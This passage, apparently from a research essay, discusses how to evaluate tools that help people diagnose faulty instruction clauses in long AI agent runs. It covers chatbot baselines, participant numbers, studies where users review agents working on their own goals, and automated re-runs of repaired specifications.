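In both groups, the chatbot alone provided more than half of the improvement over the raw trace. Without a chatbot-only condition, the report would have appeared to provide all of that improvement. The exact figures deserve some caution because each group had only ten people, with one failure per condition. Right-or-wrong scoring would have produced multiples of 10%, so the marking must have allowed partial credit. Joshi's report also recommended specific fixes, so participants could score well by repeating them.

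It therefore makes sense to score the chatbot on its own too. If it names the planted clause in 85% of cases and people using the interface do so in 80%, they would do better to accept the chatbot's answer. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) finds that coding agents locate single-line faults planted in short programs with near-perfect accuracy. Faults in long agent runs are much harder to locate, as the scores on Who&When show, but researchers shouldn't assume that the chatbot will do badly. They should use a current model for the chatbot and the same one for the interface's built-in judge, if it has one, because otherwise they may end up comparing two models.

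Each added baseline requires more participants or more time from each participant. With separate groups of 39, comparing an interface with two baselines, a log and a chatbot, takes 117 people, and more if the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. A team that can run only one baseline should probably give people in that group both the log and the chatbot, because the interface has to outperform the two used together.

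### Studies of people's own work

In most of these experiments, participants examine someone else's task. *Atlas* (2026) used a more realistic setup. Its 14 participants each submitted two research goals and then reviewed an agent's run on each, using Atlas for one run and an ordinary workspace with a chat and files for the other. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 documents and other items. People know what they meant by their own instructions, so they can notice a misreading that a stranger would miss. But nobody knows in advance which clause caused a disappointing result, so there is no known correct answer to check participants' conclusions against.

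Field use has the same limitation. After their assigned tasks, the eight experienced users of VibeTrace could keep using it on their own projects. One of them had asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat application and present the findings as a web page, but the page never appeared. The user found three errors in the trace, then read in the agent's closing summary that it had lacked the tool for writing files. This explanation is plausible and easy to test, but the published case ends with the diagnosis and doesn't report a new run.

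Software could collect better evidence from such cases by saving both versions of the specification whenever a user changes a clause after examining a trace. It could then run each version ten times overnight, provided the task has no lasting effects outside a sandbox. Over a few months, this would show how often users' repairs work on real faults. Researchers would still need planted defects to measure how many faulty clauses users overlook.
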